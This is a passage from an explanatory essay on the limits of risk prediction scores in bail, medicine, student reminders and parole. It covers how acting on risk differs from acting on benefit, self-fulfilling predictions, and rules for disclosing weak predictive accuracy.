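| Backlash | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hopeless | 6 | 12 | 53 |
| Rearrested if released | 10 | 32 | 58 |
| Rearrested if given cash bail | 8 | 14 | 57 |
| Rearrests that cash bail prevents | 2 | 18 | 1 |

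The score ranks the groups correctly and has an AUC of 0.74. But imposing cash bail on the 100 defendants with the highest risk would prevent only 1 rearrest. Choosing 100 of the 300 by lottery would prevent 7 on average, and choosing the medium-risk group would prevent 18. A more accurate risk score would not solve the problem, because the court would still be ranking people by their risk of rearrest instead of by how much bail reduces that risk.

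### When risk is a good guide to benefit

Risk is a good guide to who will benefit most from an action if the action reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, illustrate this with a treatment that halves each patient's risk, so the patients at highest risk gain most. If the treatment halves each patient's odds instead, patients near the middle of the risk range gain most.

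| Risk without treatment | Reduction if risk halves | Reduction if odds halve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 25.0 points | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 45.0 points | 8.2 points |

The two columns are nearly equal at 10%, so the distinction matters little for rare outcomes. It matters much more for rearrest or school dropout, where some people have risks well above 50%.

Doctors face this question when they decide who should have intensive treatment for high blood pressure. In SPRINT, a large randomised trial, intensive treatment cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25%. If it cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, a patient's risk falls by 5 percentage points if it starts at 20% but by only 1 if it starts at 4%, so doctors should start with the patients at highest risk.

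*The High-benefit Approach* questions whether the effect is so uniform. It describes an analysis of the SPRINT data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies with people's characteristics. Under this approach, doctors would treat the people with the largest estimated effects instead of everyone whose systolic pressure is at least 130. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the effect among Black participants differed between those who lived alone and those who lived with others.

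The researchers looked for these differences after the trial ended, and comparing enough groups will turn up some that differ by chance. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control*, another later analysis of SPRINT, found little evidence that the proportional effect varied with patients' heart, kidney and metabolic health. The clearest pattern was a larger absolute reduction in deaths among some of the sickest participants, which a uniform proportional effect would produce. A cut-off of 130 is also a crude measure of risk because it ignores age, smoking and other causes of heart disease, so an approach that beats it might not beat a good cardiovascular risk score.

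### Valuing both possible outcomes

A triage score would estimate the probability that a particular defendant belongs to each of the four types. Imai and colleagues did not build one, but they worked out how to evaluate bail decisions once somebody has put a value on each decision for each type. They set the cost of a crime by a released defendant at 1 and measure three other costs against it:

- *c* is the cost of cash bail itself.
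- *b* is the cost of a crime that happens despite cash bail, which is at most 1.
- *g* is regret, an extra penalty for imposing cash bail on someone who would not have been rearrested if released.

Releasing someone who would not have been rearrested if given cash bail also carries a matching penalty, *g* × *b*. The utilities are then as follows.

| Type | Release | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −*gb* | −*c* − *g* |
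| Preventable | −1 − *gb* | −*c* |
| Backlash | 0 | −*c* − *b* − *g* |
| Hopeless | −1 | −*c* − *b* |

Relying on an ordinary risk score amounts to setting *b* to zero, which treats a crime after cash bail as harmless. Cash bail then looks as valuable for a hopeless defendant as for a preventable one. The next table shows the gain from cash bail over release in the hypothetical court, with *c* and *g* both set to 0.1.

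| Gain per 100 defendants | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes after cash bail cost nothing (*b* = 0) | −9.0 | 15.2 | 43.8 |
| All crimes cost the same (*b* = 1) | −7.8 | 9.8 | −8.9 |

When *b* is zero, the court should impose cash bail on the medium-risk and high-risk groups, and the gain seems to be by far larger in the high-risk group. When all crimes count equally, the court should impose cash bail only on the medium-risk group.

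Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each utility to be the sum of two parts, one that depends on what happened and one that depends on what would have happened under the alternative. The total for a group then depends only on its two rearrest rates. In the high-risk group, these rates are 58% and 57%. Per 100 defendants, that could mean 5 preventable and 4 backlash defendants, or 1 preventable and no backlash defendants, but the gain from cash bail is −8.9 either way. The drawback is that a court cannot treat a backlash case as worse than the sum of its two parts.

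Estimating the two rates from past decisions also requires assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how they would have behaved. This is unusually plausible in Utah, because judges decided without a hearing and the researchers obtained the files the judges used. It would be much harder to defend in a court where judges watch defendants speak. Each kind of defendant must also have had some chance of getting each decision.

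When there are only two possible decisions, randomisation is enough to compare judges with and without the score, and the stronger assumption is needed only to evaluate the score by itself or to design a new rule. The regret terms can also be rewritten as ordinary losses in this case, so they add something new only when there are more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

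### How the verdict on Utah's score depends on the costs

For every 100 defendants, Utah judges who saw the score released 5.3 more people, and there were about 0.83 more rearrests. Assuming all rearrests count equally and there is no regret, the score was worth using if cash bail is at least 16% as bad as a rearrest (0.83/5.3). The statistical uncertainty is large. At the upper end of the 95% interval, there would be 2.3 more rearrests, and cash bail would have to be about 43% as bad as a rearrest to justify using the score.

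The figure is again 16% under the narrower accounting of a risk score, which leaves out crimes committed after cash bail. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for regret over each needless use of cash bail lowers it to about 7%.

The full analysis by Imai and colleagues, which also accounts for the defendants' records, supports the same conclusion. The more harm the analysis assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of other values for which showing judges the score was better, because judges who didn't see it were harsher. A small amount of regret widened the range further. Larger amounts had less effect, because the matching penalty for releasing someone whom cash bail would have kept out of trouble also grew.

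They also searched for the best simple rule, a decision tree with at most two levels. For missed court dates, with a small amount of regret, the best rule used much less cash bail once the costs included dates that defendants missed despite bail. A court would have to set these costs before it could say whether the score had helped, because two judges who agreed on the trial's results could still reach opposite conclusions if they set the costs differently.

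### Reminders for financial aid

In one large experiment, choosing whom to remind by risk would have been worse than choosing at random. In 2017, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, studied 25,167 community-college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Half of them, chosen at random, received texts and emails urging them to apply by the June deadline, while the other half got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share of students who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

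In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the results to estimate what would have happened if the college had reminded only half of the students, chosen in various ways. They ranked each student with models built from other students' data, so the models could not memorise that student's result.

| Half of students reminded | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
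| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effect estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect estimated by a simple model | 75% |

The first row is the usual risk-based approach, which targets the students with the most room to improve. The texts worked better on students who already had a fair chance of applying. Students who were very unlikely to apply were hard to persuade. Some had left college by the time the messages arrived, and reminders had less effect on them.

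The simple model first predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder. It then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor, which makes the effect largest for students with mid-range chances. The prediction was therefore valuable, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the students with the lowest chances should come first. Reminding the students most likely to apply would also have done fairly well. Athey and colleagues note that targeting either group might have seemed reasonable before the experiment.

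The college could have sent the reminders to everybody, since they are cheap and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone from applying. The same mistake would matter more with an expensive service. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza in which a company that offered incentives to the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than one that chose customers by the estimated effect of the offer.

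### When a risk score targets better

Estimates of benefit are noisier than estimates of risk. In a group of 200 people with a 10% risk, the estimated risk has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If 100 of them receive a treatment that lowers their risk to 8%, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, twice the size of the effect. An organisation can also estimate risk from years of ordinary records, but it usually needs a trial to estimate an effect reliably.

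Even with thousands of students, the causal forest overstated the differences between them, and in one analysis it ranked groups in the wrong order. The simple model had fewer ways to go wrong, and in simulations with half as many students, it usually kept its advantage unless the effects varied widely.

In the job-training example, choosing people by an estimate of benefit that has a correlation of 0.2 with the true benefit adds £3,510 per place compared with a lottery. Choosing by a risk score adds £5,265 if the score has a correlation of 0.3 with the benefit, even though it predicts a different quantity. But if the people at highest risk tend to gain slightly less, and the correlation is −0.1, choosing by risk loses £1,755 per place.

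*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for very poor families in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very imprecise. Choosing by risk tended to do better than a lottery, though the difference was not clear in any trial. Choosing by estimated benefit was clearly better than choosing by risk only in the trial of small classes.

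They then simulated a much better model of benefit by giving it people's actual outcomes. This time, choosing by benefit was clearly better in all five trials. It usually remained better even after they biased the data by removing some of the treated people who had done best and some of the untreated people who had done worst. No planner can know outcomes in advance, so existing data may not deliver these gains. But the result suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of informative data, more than bias in the available data.

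A planner who cares more about helping the worst-off than about the largest total gain might also choose people by risk. Where choosing by benefit worked, this preference usually had to be strong to change the result. The planner typically had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th.

A compromise is to predict risk first and then use a trial to estimate how the effect varies with risk. Philipona and colleagues compared this with a more flexible method that estimates how much each of six patient characteristics influences the effect. In simulated trials with 500 participants, the risk-based method was more accurate in most scenarios and never worse on average. It was also more accurate in most scenarios with 2,000 participants. With 5,000, the flexible method was better in about half of the scenarios and the risk-based method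 in about a quarter.

Most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants, so this favours the risk-based method in practice. But that method still needs data on treated and untreated people. An organisation with only a risk score is guessing how benefit varies with risk, and the reminders show that a plausible guess can be worse than no targeting. It could test the guess with a small trial that randomises help at several levels of risk, like the one in Johnson County, without estimating each person's benefit.

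### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A hospital that uses a score to withhold treatment can cause the bad outcomes the score predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

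But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now treats the patients who gain nothing and withholds treatment from those it would have helped. The table gives hypothetical numbers for 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 | 25 |
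| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients have died by six months under the new policy, but the model looks more accurate. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

A model's AUC can also fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose a hospital that has treated nobody starts to treat the patients its model rates as high-risk, and their rate of heart attacks falls from 30% to 15%. If low-risk patients have a rate of 10% throughout and the groups are the same size, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this would lose the reduction in heart attacks.

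Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in the AUC means in each case.

| Policy before the model | Patients treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Low-risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Low-risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | High-risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | High-risk | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies to a model with a single yes-or-no input, a mix of patients that stays the same, and an earlier policy that treated everybody alike. Real hospitals rarely meet all of these conditions, so they shouldn't use it as a test. But it does show that a high AUC isn't necessarily good news.

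Calibration is more informative here, but it also needs careful interpretation. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, in this simple setting it has changed no outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes did not depend on it. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 25% now survive, which is a warning that using the model may be harming patients. If the centre retrains the model on the new data, the prediction will fall to 25%, the gap will close, and withholding treatment will seem even more reasonable.

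Acting on a prediction can prevent evidence against it from appearing. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. If doctors never offer ECMO to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, they will not notice when better machines would have saved some of those patients.

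In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend detecting this kind of harm with a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or care teams.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) include the difference between predicting an outcome and improving it in a broader critique. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that make decisions about individuals by using machine learning to predict their future. They argue that the same flaws recur across these systems, that better technology cannot easily fix them, and that they cancel out the promised benefits. They conclude that such a system should be considered illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws.

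Besides the gap between prediction and intervention, *Against Predictive Optimization* criticises the use of measured outcomes that stand in poorly for what people care about, training data that do not match the place of use, and the limited predictability of social outcomes. It also objects that a system may work worse for some groups, that people have little chance to contest its decisions, and that they may change their behaviour to get a better score. The 2024 journal version argues more directly that these systems fail "on [their] own terms".

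Human decisions share many of these faults. A judge setting bail also has to guess what a defendant will do, usually without knowing whether cash bail would change it. Judges' information about crime comes mainly from arrests, as does the data behind the scores. The New York judges and the Pennsylvania parole interviewers also ranked people poorly by risk. If a court drops a score because of these faults, it may be left with human judgment that is less accurate and that nobody has tested.

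This reply is a strong argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify using a bad score. A flaw in a widely sold model can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, a wider reach than a flaw in one judge's reasoning. A defendant can also ask a judge to consider an unusual fact that a nine-factor score leaves out. But a published score is much easier to test and correct than a judge's intuition.

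It is reasonable to make the developer prove that a system helps, since the developer is asking for the change and usually profits from it. The test should be whether decisions improve on current practice, because no predictor could be perfect. The two sides may be closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since all four of these critics later joined Imai, Perdomo and many others in writing *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

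## How to disclose low predictive power

Judges and defendants usually can't tell how often a "high risk" label is wrong. The information people need depends on how they can use it. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know the risk among patients who trigger it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the risks among both flagged and unflagged patients, preferably measured in its own patients. A patient or defendant needs to know that a score played a part in the decision, how often people with that score have the outcome, and how to challenge the decision.

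### Five true descriptions of one flag

A developer could describe the flag in the running example in at least five ways, all of them true.

The flag has an AUC of 0.65. A researcher can use this figure to compare the flag with other predictors. Other readers may take it for the chance that a flag is correct, which is 18% here and would be lower if the outcome were rarer.

The second is that the flag is 69% accurate. This figure averages two very different groups. The flag is correct for 18% of the people it flags, which is the figure a flagged person needs, and for 94% of the people it does not. The average also omits the comparison with a rule that flags nobody, which is 90% accurate.

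Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested it on 1,881 releases from 2019. In 29% of them, the person went back to prison for a new crime within five years. RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate, but predicting that nobody would return would have been about 71% accurate. The tool missed 84% of the people who did return.

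The third description is "high risk". A reader learns from it only that the person scored above a cutoff somebody chose. Of every 100 people the flag would label this way, 82 will not have the outcome. People can also keep using a label after it has been corrected. Singh and Castillo cite reports that Catalan prison staff lowered some high RisCanvi scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still quoted the original scores when they opposed parole.

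The fourth is that 18 in 100 flagged people have the outcome. A nurse or a flagged person needs this figure most, but it is hard to interpret alone. If 18 in 100 unflagged people also had the outcome, the flag would not help predict it. Someone without a flag may feel safer than they should, because 40% of people who have the outcome are not flagged.

The fifth is that the flag is worth following only for thresholds between 6% and 18%. A hospital that has worked out its threshold needs this range, but it means almost nothing to anyone else. The two limits are the risks of unflagged and flagged people, respectively, so a notice can give the same information in plain words.

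The notice should also show how uncertain the figures are. If they came from the 1,000 cases in the example, the 95% intervals would run from about 14% to 22% for flagged people and from about 4% to 8% for unflagged people. A hospital could then be fairly confident about following the flag at thresholds between 8% and 14%, and less so outside that range. A notice for a sepsis alert with these figures might read:

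> Of every 100 patients with this alert, about 18 develop sepsis (probably between 14 and 22) and 82 do not. Of every 100 patients without it, about 6 develop sepsis (probably between 4 and 8). We measured this in 1,000 patients at this hospital last year. We have not tested whether patients do better when staff see the alert.

The last sentence matters because the other figures describe risk, and acting on a high-risk group may not help anybody in it, as the bail trials showed.

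### How people read these statements

People find it hard to work out from a test's error rates how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes a session with 160 gynaecologists, who were told how common breast cancer was among the women screened, how often mammography detected it and how often it gave a false alarm. On a multiple-choice question, only 21% then chose the correct answer, that about one in ten women with a positive result has cancer. After the doctors learned to turn the percentages into counts of women, 87% chose it.

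Most readers of a notice will not have had a training session. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 studies and found that giving counts instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%. Even with counts, about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong. A notice should therefore state the risk itself rather than leave readers to calculate it from the sensitivity and false-positive rate.

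Stating a risk as a count may also change how people feel about it. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when told that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so. One explanation is that the count made them picture 20 violent people. If so, a notice that also mentions the 82 people who will not have the outcome might help to offset this effect, though the experiment did not test this.

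People misjudge a risk more when it is described only in words. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 people taking statins information about a side effect. Some read that constipation was "common", the official European term for a risk between 1% and 10%, and others read that it affected 2.5% of patients. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the first put it at 34% on average and the second at 8%. Most of the systems that use the term "high risk" have no official range for it, so readers have even more room to guess.

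There is less reason to expect that stating a tool's accuracy will make people rely on it to the right degree. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large online experiments in which people predicted the results of speed dates with a model's help. People trusted the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the stated accuracy mattered less once they had seen how well the model did. That is reassuring for a tool whose mistakes soon come to light, but a parole board may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right.

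In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people online to make predictions about bail and loans with the help of a risk score. The participants were poor at judging how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. In Lin and colleagues' recidivism experiment, feedback on each prediction helped more than repeated reminders of the base rate.

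A general warning that a score may be wrong is even less informative than a base rate. None of these experiments tested the written warnings that courts use, and most participants made decisions that affected no one. A judge with a real defendant might take a warning more seriously, or might have read it so often that they no longer notice it. A court could test this by randomly varying the wording on its printouts, much as Dane County varied whether the judge got a printout.

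### Withholding a score

If notices have little effect, a system can make its limits clear by withholding its score when the score would not be a good enough reason to choose one action over another.

Withholding scores might reduce net benefit, as we can see with the bell-curve score from the earlier examples, which has an AUC of 0.65 and a base rate of 10%. Suppose a hospital has a threshold of 10% and its system withholds every score between 8% and 12%. Because a weak predictor puts most people near the base rate, the system would withhold scores for about 31% of patients. Net benefit would fall from 21.5 to 20.0 true positives per 1,000 if staff did nothing extra for those patients, and to 19.5 if staff treated all of them.

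The hospital therefore loses less than a tenth of the benefit by withholding almost a third of the scores. A doctor who examines those patients can make up the loss with only a little information of her own. But at a threshold far from the base rate, the system would withhold few scores, and those few might include most of the cases where a score would help.

How a system reports a withheld score also matters, since staff may read a missing score as a low one. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this using wildlife conservation data and a system that deferred uncertain cases to people. People were more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred the case to them but were not shown its prediction. Uncertain predictions can apparently lead people to the wrong answer even when they know the predictions are uncertain.

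A milder approach is to show the uncertainty of each prediction. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that this helped people decide when to trust a model. But it did not make their final decisions more accurate, probably because they had little information that the model lacked. Withholding a score is most useful when the person who takes over has other information, for example when a doctor can examine the patient.

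A system can also return the base rate instead of an individual score. This suits a patient with missing test results, or one from a group the validation study left out. A figure of 10% with the note "average for this ward" is calibrated and doesn't suggest that the system knows anything about this particular patient. It would be misleading if patients with missing results were sicker than average, so the hospital should check that first.

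In the simplest version, the software compares the risk of flagged patients with the hospital's threshold for each action. It should raise no alert for a treatment whose threshold is above that risk, but it could still raise one for a quick bedside check. Each nurse then doesn't have to work out what an 18% risk means for the decision at hand.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A developer working with noisy data can usually find many formulas that are about equally accurate, but some may flag a person whom the others do not. Whether that person counts as high-risk then depends on which formula the developer happened to choose, and neither the person nor the judge would know this.

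Singh and Castillo used records of prison releases in Catalonia to build 78 scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for facts about a prisoner's past and progress in prison. All 78 were close to the best accuracy the researchers could reach on the training data, and each made errors at similar rates for different groups of prisoners. But the systems varied considerably in how many points they gave to particular facts.

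In theory, such systems could disagree a great deal. For *K* systems that are wrong about an average of *µ* systems' worth of predictions per person, Singh and Castillo proved that

average agreement ≥ 1 − [*µ*(*K* − *µ*) − *δ*(1 − *δ*)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2],

where *δ* is the fractional part of *µ*. If 78 systems were each wrong about 35% of people, for example, an average of 27.3 systems would be wrong about each person. Two systems picked at random might then agree about only 54% of people.

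In the real data, the 78 systems agreed about 91% of the time. All of them gave the same answer for nearly 70% of people, and most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. Earlier studies of COMPAS data found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their systems may agree more because they had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score for making progress.

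The study proposes to settle the remaining disagreements by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems assigns. Castillo (2026), announcing the study in November, summed this up as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". A prisoner then counts as likely to return to prison only if all 78 systems agree. The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 people, 290 of whom would return to prison.

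| Per 1,000 people released | RisCanvi | One new system | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returners flagged | 46 | 241 | 200 |
| Others flagged | 37 | 305 | 197 |
| Return rate of flagged people | 55% | 44% | 50% |
| Return rate of unflagged people | 27% | 11% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |

Compared with a single new system, the lenient policy spares 108 people a needless flag but misses 41 more people who return to prison. It is better than the single system if missing a returner is less than about 2.6 times as bad as flagging someone needlessly (a threshold above about 27%), and better than RisCanvi at thresholds below about 49%. The two errors still have to be weighed under the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge in describing a trade-off with public safety.

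The policy's good results may also be partly due to a flaw in the training data. About 55% of people in those data returned to prison, compared with 29% in the test, because the researchers could not yet identify recent prisoners who would stay out. The systems therefore probably overestimated risk, and taking the lowest score offset some of that. Singh and Castillo compared their policy with combining the systems' answers, with choosing a system at random and with taking the highest score. They did not compare it with using a higher cut-off on one system, which might have worked about as well and would be easier to explain.

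Disclosing how much models disagree can mislead readers. In the table, only half of the people whom all 78 systems flagged went back to prison, but most readers would take a true notice that "all 78 models agree" as near certainty. Agreement means that the choice of formula made no difference to this person's result. It is very weak evidence of how predictable the person is, because models with the same inputs tend to make the same mistakes.

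Singh and Castillo defend using the lowest score only for punishment, where an overestimate harms the person being scored. If a high score gave prisoners access to a scarce drug-treatment programme, using the lowest score would turn away everyone the models disagreed about.

### What the rules require

American courts dealt with the disclosure of weak predictions fairly early. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had looked at his COMPAS scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the scores to carry a written notice with five cautions:

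- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has finished validating it in Wisconsin.
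- The developer did not design the tool for sentencing.

The court wanted the notice to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But its five cautions don't include how often people with a given score reoffend, or how much better than chance the tool is. The court had seen some figures, since a footnote in its opinion mentions validity scores from 0.50 to 0.73. If these are AUCs, 0.50 is no better than guessing. The caution about group data applies equally to an excellent predictor, because every estimated probability comes from data on other people.

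The fourth caution is the most useful, because it warns the judge that nobody knows the local error rates. The court added that once somebody has studied those rates, officials should remove the caution or report the results. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to also explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS and had refused a brief from the developer, even though it "needed all the help it could get".

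In American health care, the main duty to disclose is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users a set of 31 facts, often called a model card, about any predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so the requirement reaches most of the country.

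The regulator, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), then proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and the entire model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Most public comments on the model card opposed removing it. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the model card. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress.

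The EU's AI Act is gradually introducing disclosure requirements. It treats tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, along with many used in credit, education and medicine. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems must tell the people affected, who can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

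These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the law's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only delayed them.

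If anything, the Act's demand for an accuracy statement may be too loose. The Act lets the provider choose the measure, so the provider of a tool like RisCanvi could declare that the tool is 71.5% accurate. A regulator might object, but a standard that required the outcome rates of flagged and unflagged people would settle in advance what providers must report.

Medical researchers have a more detailed checklist, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which lists 27 items that a paper about a prediction model should cover. They include how the researchers measured discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, the results with confidence intervals, and the reasons for any cut-off. A hospital could often work out the range of useful thresholds from a paper that followed the checklist. But the checklist is voluntary and written for scientific papers, so it doesn't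 apply to a company that never publishes a study.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Figures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* cautions | In force in Wisconsin | None |
| US model card | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Performance, with no set measure |
| EU AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, with no set measure |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Discrimination, calibration and other measures used |

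None of these rules expressly requires disclosure of the two figures needed for a decision, the risk among flagged people and the risk among unflagged people where the tool will be used. Distant developers would find it hard to supply local figures, but a rule could require them to report both risks from the validation study and require buyers to check the figures later.

### Who can act on the information

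Disclosure can shift responsibility to people who can't act on what they are told. A nurse on a night shift who knows that four in five alerts are false still has to answer them, and if she ignores the wrong one, the hospital can say it warned her. Similarly, a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Loomis* argued that the cautions don't convey how serious the criticisms of the tool are, and that judges are poorly equipped to assess them. A trial judge with a full caseload is unlikely to get clear answers about COMPAS if the state's highest court could not.

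Defendants are in an even weaker position. Singh and Castillo point out that prisoners usually can't see how a tool calculates their scores, so they can't show that an equally good formula would have given them a lower one. Their policy automatically gives every prisoner the result of a successful appeal, and the institution bears the consequences of the uncertainty. That protects people who would never read a notice or could not afford a lawyer.

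ONC justified abolishing the model card by arguing that clinicians rarely opened it while caring for patients and that the burden on developers discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic accepts the point about clinicians but argues that they were never the main readers. A hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use the model card to reject a tool, or to compare the developer's promises with the tool's later performance. From the end of December, a hospital will have this information only if its contract requires it.

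The reply is convincing because the teams that choose and configure a tool, unlike the nurse, can refuse to buy it, change its cut-off, or switch off its alerts for decisions where it is too weak. The objection is a good reason to give those teams the detailed figures and to spare the nurse any alert that could not justify the recommended action. But the figures still have to be collected, because nobody can configure a tool sensibly without them.

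Records of what happens after a decision can show what a developer's statement leaves out. In Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Nonalgorithmic notes that the public learned this only because the government kept records and someone obtained them through a lawsuit. It recommends that hospitals keep similar records of the alerts their staff override.

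A rule that leaves each hospital to check a weak predictor alone gives the work to the organisations least able to do it, because many hospitals are too small. Suppose a small hospital records 50 sepsis alerts in a year, and 9 of those patients have sepsis. The 95% interval for the risk after an alert runs from about 10% to 31%, so the hospital can't tell whether the alert is useful at a threshold of 15%. A developer with hundreds of customers could pool their results and answer the question for hospitals of that kind within months.
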